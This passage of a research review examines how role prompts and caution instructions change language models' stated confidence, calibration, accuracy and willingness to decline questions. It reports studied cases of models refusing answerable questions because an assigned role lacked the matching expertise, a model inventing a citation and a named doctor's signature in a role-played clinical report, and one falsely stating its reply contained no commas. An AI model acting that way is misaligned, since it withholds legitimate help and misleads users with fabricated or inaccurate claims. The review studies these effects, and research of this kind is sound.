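
overplacement = (estimated score in the role − actual score in the role) − (estimated score as itself − actual score as itself)

Suppose a model predicts that it will get 70% right as itself, 90% as an expert and 30% as a layman, but gets 60% right each time. Its overplacement score is (90 − 60) − (70 − 60), or 20 points, for the expert and (30 − 60) − (70 − 60), or −40 points, for the layman. When accuracy is the same in every role, the score is just the difference between the two predictions. In psychology, overplacement usually means ranking oneself too high, but here a positive score means that the model overestimates accuracy more for the role than for itself.

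All three models had clearly positive scores for the expert and clearly negative ones for the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also had negative scores for the randomly chosen person, while Claude's was close to zero. Accuracy stayed roughly the same across roles, so the scores mostly reflect different expectations.

Xu and colleagues used "You are a" followed by the role to get the models' answers, but they measured confidence differently. They described a person called A, for instance as an expert in physics, and asked how many questions A could answer correctly. The results therefore don't establish that "You are an expert" makes a model surer of its own answers. A low estimate for a layman facing PhD-level physics is reasonable, and it counts as an error here only because the model still answers with its own knowledge when it plays the layman. The experiment shows that the models gave sensible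 estimates for experts and laymen, and that the role did not make their answers match those estimates.

A second experiment in the same paper used prompts closer to ordinary role prompts. The models took on roles that combined a race, a gender and an age group, and this time both prompts addressed the model as "you". Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in all of these roles, and more as women than as men. GPT-4o's estimates were much more even. Accuracy again changed little. Xu and colleagues describe the Asian role as the most confident in one place and as especially underconfident in another, so the ranking of particular groups deserves less weight than the general drop in confidence. The result suggests that a role can lower some models' stated confidence with little effect on their accuracy.

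### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways, and no one has varied these one at a time. One difference is that "expert" and "layman" describe how much a person knows, which is directly relevant to a test score, while "cautious" describes how a person behaves. A cautious person may know as much as a confident one, and the word doesn't indicate how far to lower a confidence estimate.

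The timing of the ratings may also matter. ChatGPT rated each answer in the same reply, after writing out an argument for it. The models in the later study gave their estimates without answering the questions, so they had little to base them on except the questions and the role. They also estimated a score out of ten for a group of questions, whereas ChatGPT gave a percentage for each answer. ChatGPT was also an older model, and roles may have affected it less.

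Work on personality suggests a role can also affect confidence in individual judgments. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, descriptions of people with high or low levels of five personality traits. The models judged how relevant a document was to a search query and rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a judgment as correct if it matched a human assessor's.

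High neuroticism, a tendency to worry, reduced confidence in both wrong and correct judgments. High conscientiousness kept confidence high when the model was right, but did too little to reduce it when the model was wrong. Low conscientiousness gave the best balance, though few users would choose it if they wanted careful work.

These descriptions may have had more effect than "cautious" because they were more elaborate. The task also differs from answering factual questions, since assessors can reasonably disagree about relevance. But the results for neuroticism and conscientiousness seem to come from shifting all the confidence scores down or up, not from better discrimination.

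### What a scientist role would combine

"You are a cautious scientist" contains both kinds of description. "Scientist" implies knowledge, which Xu and colleagues' evidence suggests should raise confidence. "Cautious" should lower it, but did not in Xiong and colleagues' experiment. If "scientist" has more influence than "cautious", the prompt could make an overconfident model slightly more overconfident. Conscientiousness, arguably the trait people most associate with a good scientist, also kept confidence high in the relevance experiment.

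A role may change a model's wording and its stated confidence in different directions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles encourage longer answers, more cautious language and more structured recommendations. A model in a scientist's role could therefore add caveats to an answer and still state 95% confidence in it. Whether that 95% is justified would also depend on any gain in accuracy from the role. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually improve performance or have no significant effect on it.

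A direct test would compare a plain prompt with prompts to play a scientist, a cautious person and a cautious scientist, using the same questions and the same request for confidence. It would show whether the effects of "cautious" and "scientist" cancel out, and whether AUROC improves or stated confidence only shifts. No published study seems to have made this comparison with a current model.

### Several guesses with probabilities

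The illustrative prompt at the start also asks for three possible answers with probabilities. Xiong and colleagues took their version of this procedure from Tian and colleagues and call it Top-K, where K is the number of guesses. Having to name alternatives is meant to make the model less likely to put all its confidence on one answer.

The table compares GPT-3.5's results under this procedure with its results when it was asked only for an answer and its confidence, and when it was asked to reason step by step first.

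| Question set | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, several guesses | ECE, plain | ECE, step by step | ECE, several guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 28.0% | 80.3% | 22.8% | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Working out dates | 47.0% | 73.2% | 33.3% | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| General knowledge with inference | 65.8% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Professional law | 45.5% | 51.7% | 42.2% | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
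| Business ethics | 67.0% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Listing several guesses reduced the ECE on all five sets compared with the plain prompt. On arithmetic, if the model was overconfident throughout, the figures imply that its average confidence fell from about 94% to about 42%, far more than any effect of calling it cautious. Discrimination also improved, with an average AUROC across the five sets of 0.65 with several guesses, compared with about 0.56 with step-by-step reasoning.

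Asking for several guesses lowered accuracy on four of the five sets and left it unchanged on business ethics. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 57 percentage points lower on arithmetic and 40 points lower on dates, probably because the prompt asks for guesses straight away and leaves no room for working. The step-by-step prompt is much better for arithmetic, where it also had the lower ECE. On business ethics, where step-by-step reasoning did not help, asking for several guesses gave better results on both accuracy and ECE.

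The benefit of Top-K also depends on the baseline. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it cut Llama-3-70B's average ECE from 0.27 with a plain prompt to 0.17. Zhou, Jin and colleagues tested a compressed version of the same model, which already had an ECE of 0.12 when it reasoned step by step. Adding Top-K raised the ECE to 0.19 and lowered AUROC from 0.57 to 0.54. Asking for alternatives may correct a model that answers too hastily but do little for one that has already worked through the problem.

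### Estimating a score without answering

Xu and colleagues proposed a different procedure, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), and also used it in the role experiments. One prompt shows the model ten questions and asks only how many it can answer correctly, and a separate prompt asks for the answers. As a control, they used a quiz prompt that also asked for a score out of ten, but only after the model had answered the questions. Comparing AFCE with this control separates the effect of not answering from the effect of estimating a score for a whole group.

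The table gives each method's ECE, averaged over three subjects at three levels of difficulty. These averages come from the individual results because the paper swaps its own averages for Claude and GPT-4o.

| Model | Confidence with each answer | Several guesses | Ten answers, then a score | Score without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
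| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

AFCE had the lowest average for every model. For Claude, estimating a score after answering did worse than the plain prompt, so the gain must come from leaving the answers out. AFCE also barely changed average accuracy, while Top-K reduced it by 0.7 percentage points for Llama, 3.8 for Claude and 3.2 for GPT-4o.

AFCE improved calibration most on the hardest questions. GPT-4o's ECE on PhD-level chemistry fell from 0.49 to 0.16. On easy questions, AFCE could make calibration worse. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right with either method, but its ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17 because its predicted score was too low. On 100 difficult short-answer questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence with the plain prompt was 87%, but it got 31% right. With AFCE, its predicted score was 25% and it got 36% right, so it was underconfident, but by a much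 smaller margin.

Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes up the model's attention, so it falls back on a standard confidence figure, but they did not test this explanation. A more basic limit of the method is that it gives one estimate for ten questions, so a user can't tell which answers to check. The estimate might help a user decide whether to give the model a whole batch of chemistry questions, but the other procedures are more useful for a single question.

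### The same answer from the model or the user

If answering a question inflates a model's confidence, the model might be less overconfident about an answer that seems to come from someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on the six open models. For each MMLU question, they placed each of the four options either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. An answer counted as the model's "own" if it appeared in the model's reply, even though the model had not chosen most of these options itself.

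The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice from seven labels ranging from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) were when the answer was presented as the model's own. They later repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

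| Measure of confidence | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +0.10 | +7.6 points | +0.08 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 points | +0.18 | +11.2 points | +0.09 |
| Verbal label | +26.8 points | +0.26 | +22.2 points | +0.11 |

The direction is surprising, because assistants often defer to their users, which should make them more confident in a user's answer. The size of the effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in one Qwen model and under 2 in the larger Llama. The wording of the request also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so where the answer appeared may not explain the whole effect.

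The fall in ECE is less impressive than it looks, because only one option in four is correct, and an overconfident model will look better calibrated if it lowers its confidence in every option. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, and they found no clear separation between the confidence given to correct and incorrect options. They did find the same pattern with open-ended questions, where the ECE for stated percentages was 0.15 higher for the model's own answers.

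A user can ask for an answer, paste it into a new message and ask how likely it is to be correct. This resembles the fresh-session procedure that Xiong and colleagues tested, which had the most consistent advantage over the plain prompt on GPT-4. Neither method requires the model to play a role. If an experimenter asks a model playing a cautious scientist to rate an answer within the same reply, the rating reflects both the role and the model's bias in favor of its own answers.

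Only one of four options can be correct, so a model's confidences in them should total 100%. Even when the options came from the user, the totals averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure. When the options appeared as the model's own, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%. The illustrative prompt rules this out by asking for probabilities that add up to 100%, but the model can still favor the wrong answer.

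## Expert roles and the accuracy of answers

Models predict higher scores for experts than for laymen, which would be reasonable if playing an expert improved their answers. Two experiments from 2023 gave conflicting results on whether it does, and most larger ones since then have found little or no gain on factual questions. None of them tested an uncertain scientist. Their prompts usually describe the expert as "excellent" or "world-class", so the results are better evidence about the effect of "scientist" in the illustrative prompt than about the effect of "cautious".

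### Math teachers, farmers and careless students

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe some of the largest reported gains. They used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, the same one that Xiong and colleagues told to be cautious or confident. For arithmetic, their prompt told the model that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was one of its students. They followed this with a reply accepting the role, chosen from several that ChatGPT had written, and then the question. Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 sets of reasoning problems, including from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

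They also compared eight roles on AQuA and on SVAMP, another arithmetic set.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math rookie | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The model did almost exactly as well in the police officer role as in the mathematician role, so expertise explains little of the gain. Only the two roles that implied poor math made it do worse on both sets than it did with no role.

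Naming the role in a single sentence, "You are a math teacher", raised accuracy on AQuA to 57.1%, about a third of the gain from the full prompt. The rest came from praising the teacher, describing the user as a student and adding the model's enthusiastic acceptance of the role.

### A search through 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, looked for a role that would help with factual questions in general. They tested 162 roles, from occupations to family members, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They gave open models from four families each role in two forms, such as "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer". Compared with using no role, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, including "ecologist" for one Mistral model, and none significantly improved it. Roles that matched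 the subject of the question did better than roles that didn't, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

Accuracy rose substantially when Zheng and colleagues chose the best role for each question after seeing the results. This is weak evidence that roles help, because 162 attempts at a question with four options would usually include a correct one even if roles only changed the model's guesses. In practice, the role has to be chosen before the correct answer is known, and the methods they tried for predicting the best role did little better than picking one at random.

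Later work on open models also gave mixed results. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, found that role prompts reduced Llama 3's accuracy on 7 of 12 sets of reasoning problems. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine models on 27 tasks. Moderately specific expert roles, such as "expert in ancient history", improved Llama-3.1-70B's performance on 37% of the tasks and made it significantly worse on none. But very narrow expert roles made Gemma-2-27B worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they improved.

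The same study included roles that should have had no effect, such as a name or a favorite color. In the worst case, one of these irrelevant details lowered a model's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. A change in accuracy after adding "You are a scientist" therefore doesn't show that the model responded to the idea of a scientist, since any added sentence might have changed its accuracy.

### Expert roles on PhD-level questions

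In their user guides, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer." Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested this advice on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65%, and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.

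Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, because its answers vary from run to run. The expert prompts began "You are a world-class expert in" and named a field. Three other prompts described a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The baseline had none of these roles, but the standard instructions still called the model "a very intelligent assistant", which may leave less room for the expert prompts to improve on it.

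Basil and colleagues report risk differences, or accuracy with the role minus baseline accuracy. On GPQA, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy. Matching the expert to the subject didn't help either. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's.

The only significant gain on GPQA came when Gemini 2.5 Flash played a young child. Its accuracy rose by 9.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 16.4. The p-value was 0.005, which means chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 200 comparisons, and the study made dozens. The same role made o4-mini worse, so humility may not explain the gain, even though the child is the only role in the study that involves admitting mistakes. Basil and colleagues regard the gain as a quirk of the model.

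On MMLU-Pro, expert roles gave no significant improvement in five of the six models, and the researchers counted nine significant declines. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better in all five expert roles. As an engineering expert, it gained 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 14.8. The questions covered only three subjects, so at least two of the five experts had the wrong specialty. Relevant expertise therefore can't fully explain the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such improvement.

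### Refusals that fit the role

Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted differently when its role had the wrong specialty. It declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. An economist might reasonably decline a question about physics, and the model imitated that limit. The role gave the model a reason to refuse without removing any of its knowledge. If refusals count as wrong, refusing 42% of the time limits accuracy to 58%.

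A user could easily mistake such a refusal for a sign that the model is unsure. Admitting ignorance helps when the model does it mostly on questions it would get wrong, but here the mismatch between the role and the subject prompted the refusal. The illustrative prompt names no field, so it may be less likely to cause this problem than "You are a cautious chemist" would be for a question about law, though no one seems to have tested this.

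Accuracy may fall under the toddler and layperson roles for a similar reason. Like the small model that Joshi and colleagues trained, a model playing a toddler may give a false answer even though it has worked out the true one. Playing a physicist would help only if the model had been giving worse answers than it could, which would explain why ignorant roles lower accuracy more reliably than expert roles raise it.

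### Lower accuracy and higher ratings

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles can lower accuracy while improving the ratings answers receive. In their main comparison on MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a role of a few words and 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks, and had another language model rate each answer from 1 to 10.

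The table shows results for three small models without a role and with an expert role matched to the task. The last four columns are ratings.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Writing | Extracting information | Science and technology | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.20 → 7.30 | 6.15 → 6.35 | 7.95 → 8.55 | 7.40 → 6.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.35 → 7.20 | 5.55 → 7.20 | 8.28 → 8.75 | 8.30 → 7.15 |
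| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.05 → 7.45 | 8.98 → 6.25 | 9.05 → 8.10 | 9.00 → 7.35 |

Accuracy fell for all three models. Qwen's and Llama's ratings rose for extraction and for science and technology, while Mistral's fell in every category. Each category has only ten tasks, so a change as small as Qwen's 0.10 in the writing category means little.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of task depend on different stages of training. Models learn facts when they learn to predict text, and they learn to adopt a format or tone when further training turns them into assistants. A role might strengthen a model's ability to adopt a format or tone but interfere with its recall of facts. Hu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for the lower scores on MMLU, and their experiment didn't measure the interference directly.

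Some of the loss may come from how the researchers scored MMLU. They compared the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after each question instead of having the models write answers, so a role could change the result by making a model less likely to reply with a bare letter. On social science questions, Llama fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing. Its "expert" role only described a very helpful assistant, and the same description lowered its score on the miscellaneous subjects by just six points. The social science drop therefore looks more like a disturbance of the letter probabilities than a loss of knowledge.

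The science and technology role comes fairly close to an uncertain scientist, since its longer versions describe an expert who clearly separates established facts from hypotheses. With this role, Qwen's rating for science and technology rose by 0.60, but its accuracy on MMLU's science and technology questions stayed at 68.3%. According to Hu and colleagues, the role adds no factual knowledge but moves answers towards the structured format that the judge expects.

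Telling a model to check its work doesn't ensure that it will. The mathematician role includes an instruction to double-check every calculation. Mistral correctly calculated without the role that two dice total at least 3 with probability 35/36, but with the role it added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes with a total below 3. The judge noticed the error and lowered the rating from 9 to 1.5, though this is only one example, which the authors selected.

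### What a judge's rating measures

A judge model can detect mistakes like that one and assess whether an answer is complete and well organized, but it can't reliably detect false claims that it would also make or can't check. The MT-Bench rating also combines accuracy with helpfulness, relevance, depth and clarity, so it can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls.

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and a judge rated each answer out of five on six criteria. The most carefully selected expert roles raised the rating for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01. The overall average barely changed, and on science questions it was highest with no role.

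Even a separate rating for accuracy depends on which model is judging. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models judge the same 200 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response written with a role and one without. Qwen and Gemini scored the responses with a role slightly higher for factual correctness, while GPT and Claude scored them lower. All four rated those responses as more complete. A higher rating is therefore better evidence that a role improved the form of an answer than that it made the answer true.

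### Depth gained and instructions missed

Ji and colleagues started from real conversations in which users had assigned a role and then asked for something substantial, such as a clinical guideline or a piece of code. They wrote each request with and without the role, and added the same requirements to both versions. A program could check these requirements, which included word limits, forbidden words and fixed closing phrases. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

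The table gives results with and without the role for four of the eight models. Depth, completeness and avoidance of unsupported details are rated out of five.

| Model | Expert depth | Completeness | Avoids unsupported details | Follows all added requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 3.78 → 4.58 | 4.78 → 4.75 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 3.89 → 4.40 | 4.88 → 4.93 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
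| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.16 → 4.35 | 4.72 → 4.64 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.05 → 3.82 | 4.78 → 4.73 | 74.9% → 58.0% |

The gains in depth were sometimes large. When the request for code to predict sepsis included "as a data scientist", the model produced a warning that the usual fluid treatment could be dangerous for patients with a brain injury. Without the role, it described a generic prediction method. Of the eight models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained in neither depth nor completeness.

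All eight models followed the added requirements less often when given a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. In one case, the user asked for a search pattern in a reply without commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. When given the role of an analyst, it added an explanation that used four commas and said the pattern contained none.

This could matter for the illustrative prompt, which combines a role with precise requirements. The role might lead the model to leave out "something else" or give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Ji and colleagues didn't test requirements of this kind, so the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

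The role had a smaller and less certain effect on unsupported details, which were statistics, citations and names that nothing in the conversation supported. The researchers counted these details but did not check whether they were false. In responses of similar length, the role made no clear difference. But it made responses longer, which left more room for such details and gave users more to check.

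In one example, a model without a role was asked for a detailed case study of a patient. It refused to invent images and offered a modified version. When given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote a full clinical report, and in a later turn it added a journal citation and the signature of a named doctor at a named hospital. With the role, its ratings for depth and completeness rose from 1 to 5, while its rating for avoiding unsupported details fell from 5 to 2.6. A role that encourages a model to produce the usual contents of a scientific document may also encourage it to invent references.

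### Whether reasoning has replaced the benefit

Kong and colleagues argued that role-play helped ChatGPT by prompting it to reason step by step, as a teacher does when explaining a problem. Their results support this. The role raised accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points on the three problem sets where ChatGPT didn't normally write out its reasoning, and by an average of about 3 points on the other nine.

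The largest gain came on a task that required joining the last letters of several words, where accuracy rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. Asking the model to "think step by step" raised it only to 53.2%. Some of the role prompts also described a procedure. For a puzzle about people exchanging objects, the prompt cast the model as a "recorder" who would "fully record the whole process".

Models now often reason without being prompted to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models not to show their working, but the models still answered at length about a third of the time. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models. If roles helped mainly by prompting a model to reason, they would add little when the model already does so.

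This is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied the role while controlling whether the same model reasoned. The evidence from models trained to reason is mixed. Hu and colleagues tested two small models of this kind and found that roles of any kind improved their ratings on reasoning, coding and science tasks. The matching expert role was little better than the others, which suggests that the choice of role hardly mattered, but the models still gained something from the added text. Kong and colleagues also found that a role raised ChatGPT's score on AQuA by 10 points, even though the model already wrote out its working there.

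Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) seem to provide stronger counter-evidence in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined expert roles with a request to think step by step, tested 20 models, and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points. The combination beat both a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt without a role in about two thirds of cases. But for each model and task, they reported only the results for the best role and position in the prompt. This favors roles, because the other prompts weren't chosen from several versions. They also didn't test models trained to reason.

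Gemma 3 12B's 44-point gain on AQuA, from 23% to 67%, also probably had little to do with expertise. Without a role, the model scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, yet it got about 85% of school arithmetic problems right. The scoring program took the earliest text that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it may have misread many of Gemma's replies until the role changed their format. The roles from the researchers' list changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by less than 2.5 points on six of the seven tasks, compared with the better of the other two prompts. "Scientist" was on that list, but the roles that most often helped across all models were mathematician, literacy specialist and polymath.

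The early and later results may also differ because the studies used different kinds of questions. Joining letters or tracking objects requires a model to work through steps, and a role can prompt it to do so. Many MMLU and GPQA questions also require facts, which a role cannot supply if the model has not learned them.

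## Cautious instructions and the decision not to answer

A role can make a model decline questions it could have answered, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when its assigned specialty didn't match the subject. A cautious instruction would be more useful if it made a model decline mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Davis's small test of "yo be real" suggested that GPT-3 often expressed doubt about the wrong questions. There is now a much larger test, but it uses models that read images.

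### "Be highly cautious"

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 multiple-choice questions about images. Each question has four specific options and a fifth, "None of the above", which is correct for 14.57% of the questions. One image shows a table with a loaf of bread but no sandwich. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the better open models, answered that there was one sandwich.

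The researchers gave 20 open models the questions with a plain prompt, and again with an added instruction that included the sentence "Be highly cautious." The instruction was to avoid overconfident guessing and to choose "None of the above" if the image didn't clearly support another option. It specifies how to answer without assigning a role, and it is more explicit than "You are a cautious scientist" because it names the option to choose when in doubt.

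| Average of 20 models | Plain prompt | Cautious instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "None of the above" | 8.21% | 14.97% |
| Correct rejections (chose it when it was correct) | 25.74% | 37.43% |
| False rejections (chose it when another option was correct) | 5.23% | 11.15% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.67% | 60.63% |

The models correctly identified more of the questions that had no correct specific option, but they also rejected correct options more than twice as often. Because most questions do have a correct specific option, false rejections increased by about 51 per 1,000 questions, while correct rejections increased by only about 17.

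The test's design may explain some of the false rejections. "None of the above" means that all four options are wrong, which is different from "I can't tell". The test gave a model no way to indicate that it was undecided between two plausible options, and the instruction was to choose "None of the above" in that case.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Both kinds of rejection became more common, so the rates alone don't show whether the models got better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates this ability from the readiness to give a particular response. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates the difference with someone who looks out of the window to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. A person who drives whenever they see a cloud will rarely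 get wet but will often drive on dry days, without being any better at predicting rain.

In HumbleBench, a correct rejection is a hit and a false rejection is a false alarm. Signal detection theory assumes that a model has some evidence that all four options are wrong, and chooses "None of the above" when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from question to question but is stronger on average when all the options are wrong. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of question. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

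d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% gives 0, and 16% gives about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. A high c means it is biased against choosing "None of the above".

With the plain prompt, the average hit rate of 25.74% gives a z of −0.65, and the average false-alarm rate of 5.23% gives −1.62. With the cautious instruction, z is −0.32 for hits and −1.22 for false alarms.

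| Prompt | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.65 + 1.62 = 0.97 | ½ × (0.65 + 1.62) = 1.14 |
| Cautious | −0.32 + 1.22 = 0.90 | ½ × (0.32 + 1.22) = 0.77 |

The criterion fell by about a third, while sensitivity didn't improve and may have dropped slightly. The instruction made the models more likely to reject the options but no better at recognizing when they should.

Tong and colleagues report higher values, with d′ going from 1.15 to 1.02 and c from 1.27 to 0.86, because they calculated both for each model and then averaged them. The order matters because z changes steeply at very low rates. Molmo-D's false-alarm rate of 0.51% gives a z of −2.57, and Cambrian's rate of 28.64% gives −0.56. These average to −1.57, but the average of the two rates, 14.6%, gives a z of −1.05. The paper's method is better because averaging the rates first gives too much weight to the few models that reject options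 often, but both methods lead to the same conclusion.

The results for individual models also support this. The criterion moved towards "None of the above" in 18 of the 20 models, while d′ fell by more than 0.1 in ten and rose by more than 0.1 in two. More than half of the average fall in d′ comes from two models, DeepSeek-VL2 and Molmo-D. Both also lost over 20 points of accuracy when the researchers only shuffled the answer options, so they may react badly to any change in the prompt. Without them, the average d′ falls by only about 0.06. It seems safer to say that the instruction didn't improve sensitivity than to say that it reduced sensitivity.

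One model, Ovis-2, did improve clearly. Its d′ rose from 0.70 to 1.21 and its accuracy from 65% to 71%, but it chose "None of the above" less often than before. The shuffling test showed that Ovis-2 tends to pick the last option, which in the standard test is always "None of the above". The instruction may have disrupted this tendency.

### Why the "humility score" rose

HumbleBench has its own summary measure of how well a model handles "None of the above":

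humility score = ½ × [correct-rejection rate + (1 − false-rejection rate)]

The cautious instruction raised the average score from 60.25% to 63.14%. Correct rejections rose by 11.7 percentage points and false rejections by 5.9, so the score rose by half the difference. This increase may not show better judgment, because the score gives equal weight to both kinds of question, although one is nearly six times as common as the other.

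A change in the criterion alone can produce such a rise. If d′ had stayed at 0.97 while c fell to 0.77, the models would have made 38.8% correct rejections and 10.5% false ones, for a score of 64.2%, which is higher than their actual score. Tong and colleagues warn that the score depends on the threshold and attribute most of the gain to the threshold.

Another test replaced every image with random noise, so "None of the above" was the only defensible answer. The models still chose a specific option almost half the time. An instruction to rely strictly on visual evidence reduced this to about a third. Since rejecting every option was always correct in this test, the instruction would have helped even if it only made the models more willing to reject, without making them better at judging when to do so.

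### Refusals and unanswerable questions

The pattern extends beyond images. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used eight kinds of system prompt with different priorities to test whether 13 models refused unsafe requests and answered safe ones. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that emphasized refusal and 0.55 with prompts that emphasized direct answers, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. Effects on sensitivity were smaller and less consistent.

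One kind of prompt told models to answer only when the evidence supported it, which resembles the illustrative prompt's request not to sound more certain than the evidence allows. Its average d′ was 2.25, lower than the 2.46 for prompts that emphasized direct answers. But refusing a dangerous request is different from admitting ignorance, and the three most advanced models answered no more than 30 requests each. The study is better evidence about how system prompts work in general than about scientific caution.

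In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took exam questions with images and made about half of them unanswerable, for instance by masking part of the image. They then added an instruction that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer. The share of unanswerable questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined rose from 1.2% to 41.7%. Its accuracy on the answerable ones went from 60.7% to 59.7%, a change well within the margin of error.

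This is a large practical gain, but it doesn't require better sensitivity. Claude almost never declined with the standard prompt, so its threshold was extremely high. Lowering a threshold that high makes a model decline many more unanswerable questions before it declines many answerable ones. For example, if d′ stayed at 1.5 and the criterion fell from 3.0 to 0.96, a model would go from declining 1.2% of unanswerable questions to declining 41.7%, while declining only about 4% of answerable ones.

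GPT-5 made a similar gain but lost more accuracy. It declined 37.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 4.9%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 68.3% to 61.8%. Asking it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, without the warning about consequences, had about the same effect, so the prompt may not need to sound severe.

### One sentence of doubt

A cautious role might also work indirectly, by leading a model to write doubts into its reasoning. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested the effect of such doubts by inserting them. Each model first reasoned about a question with a search or retrieval tool available. The researchers cut the text just before the reasoning ended and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then continued and either answered or called the tool. The text before the inserted sentence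 was identical in both versions, so the sentence must have caused any average difference between them.

In one example, a model had worked out that Gandhi couldn't have watched the television show *Bonanza*, because he died in 1948 and the show began in 1959. After the sentence of doubt, it called for a web search to confirm the dates.

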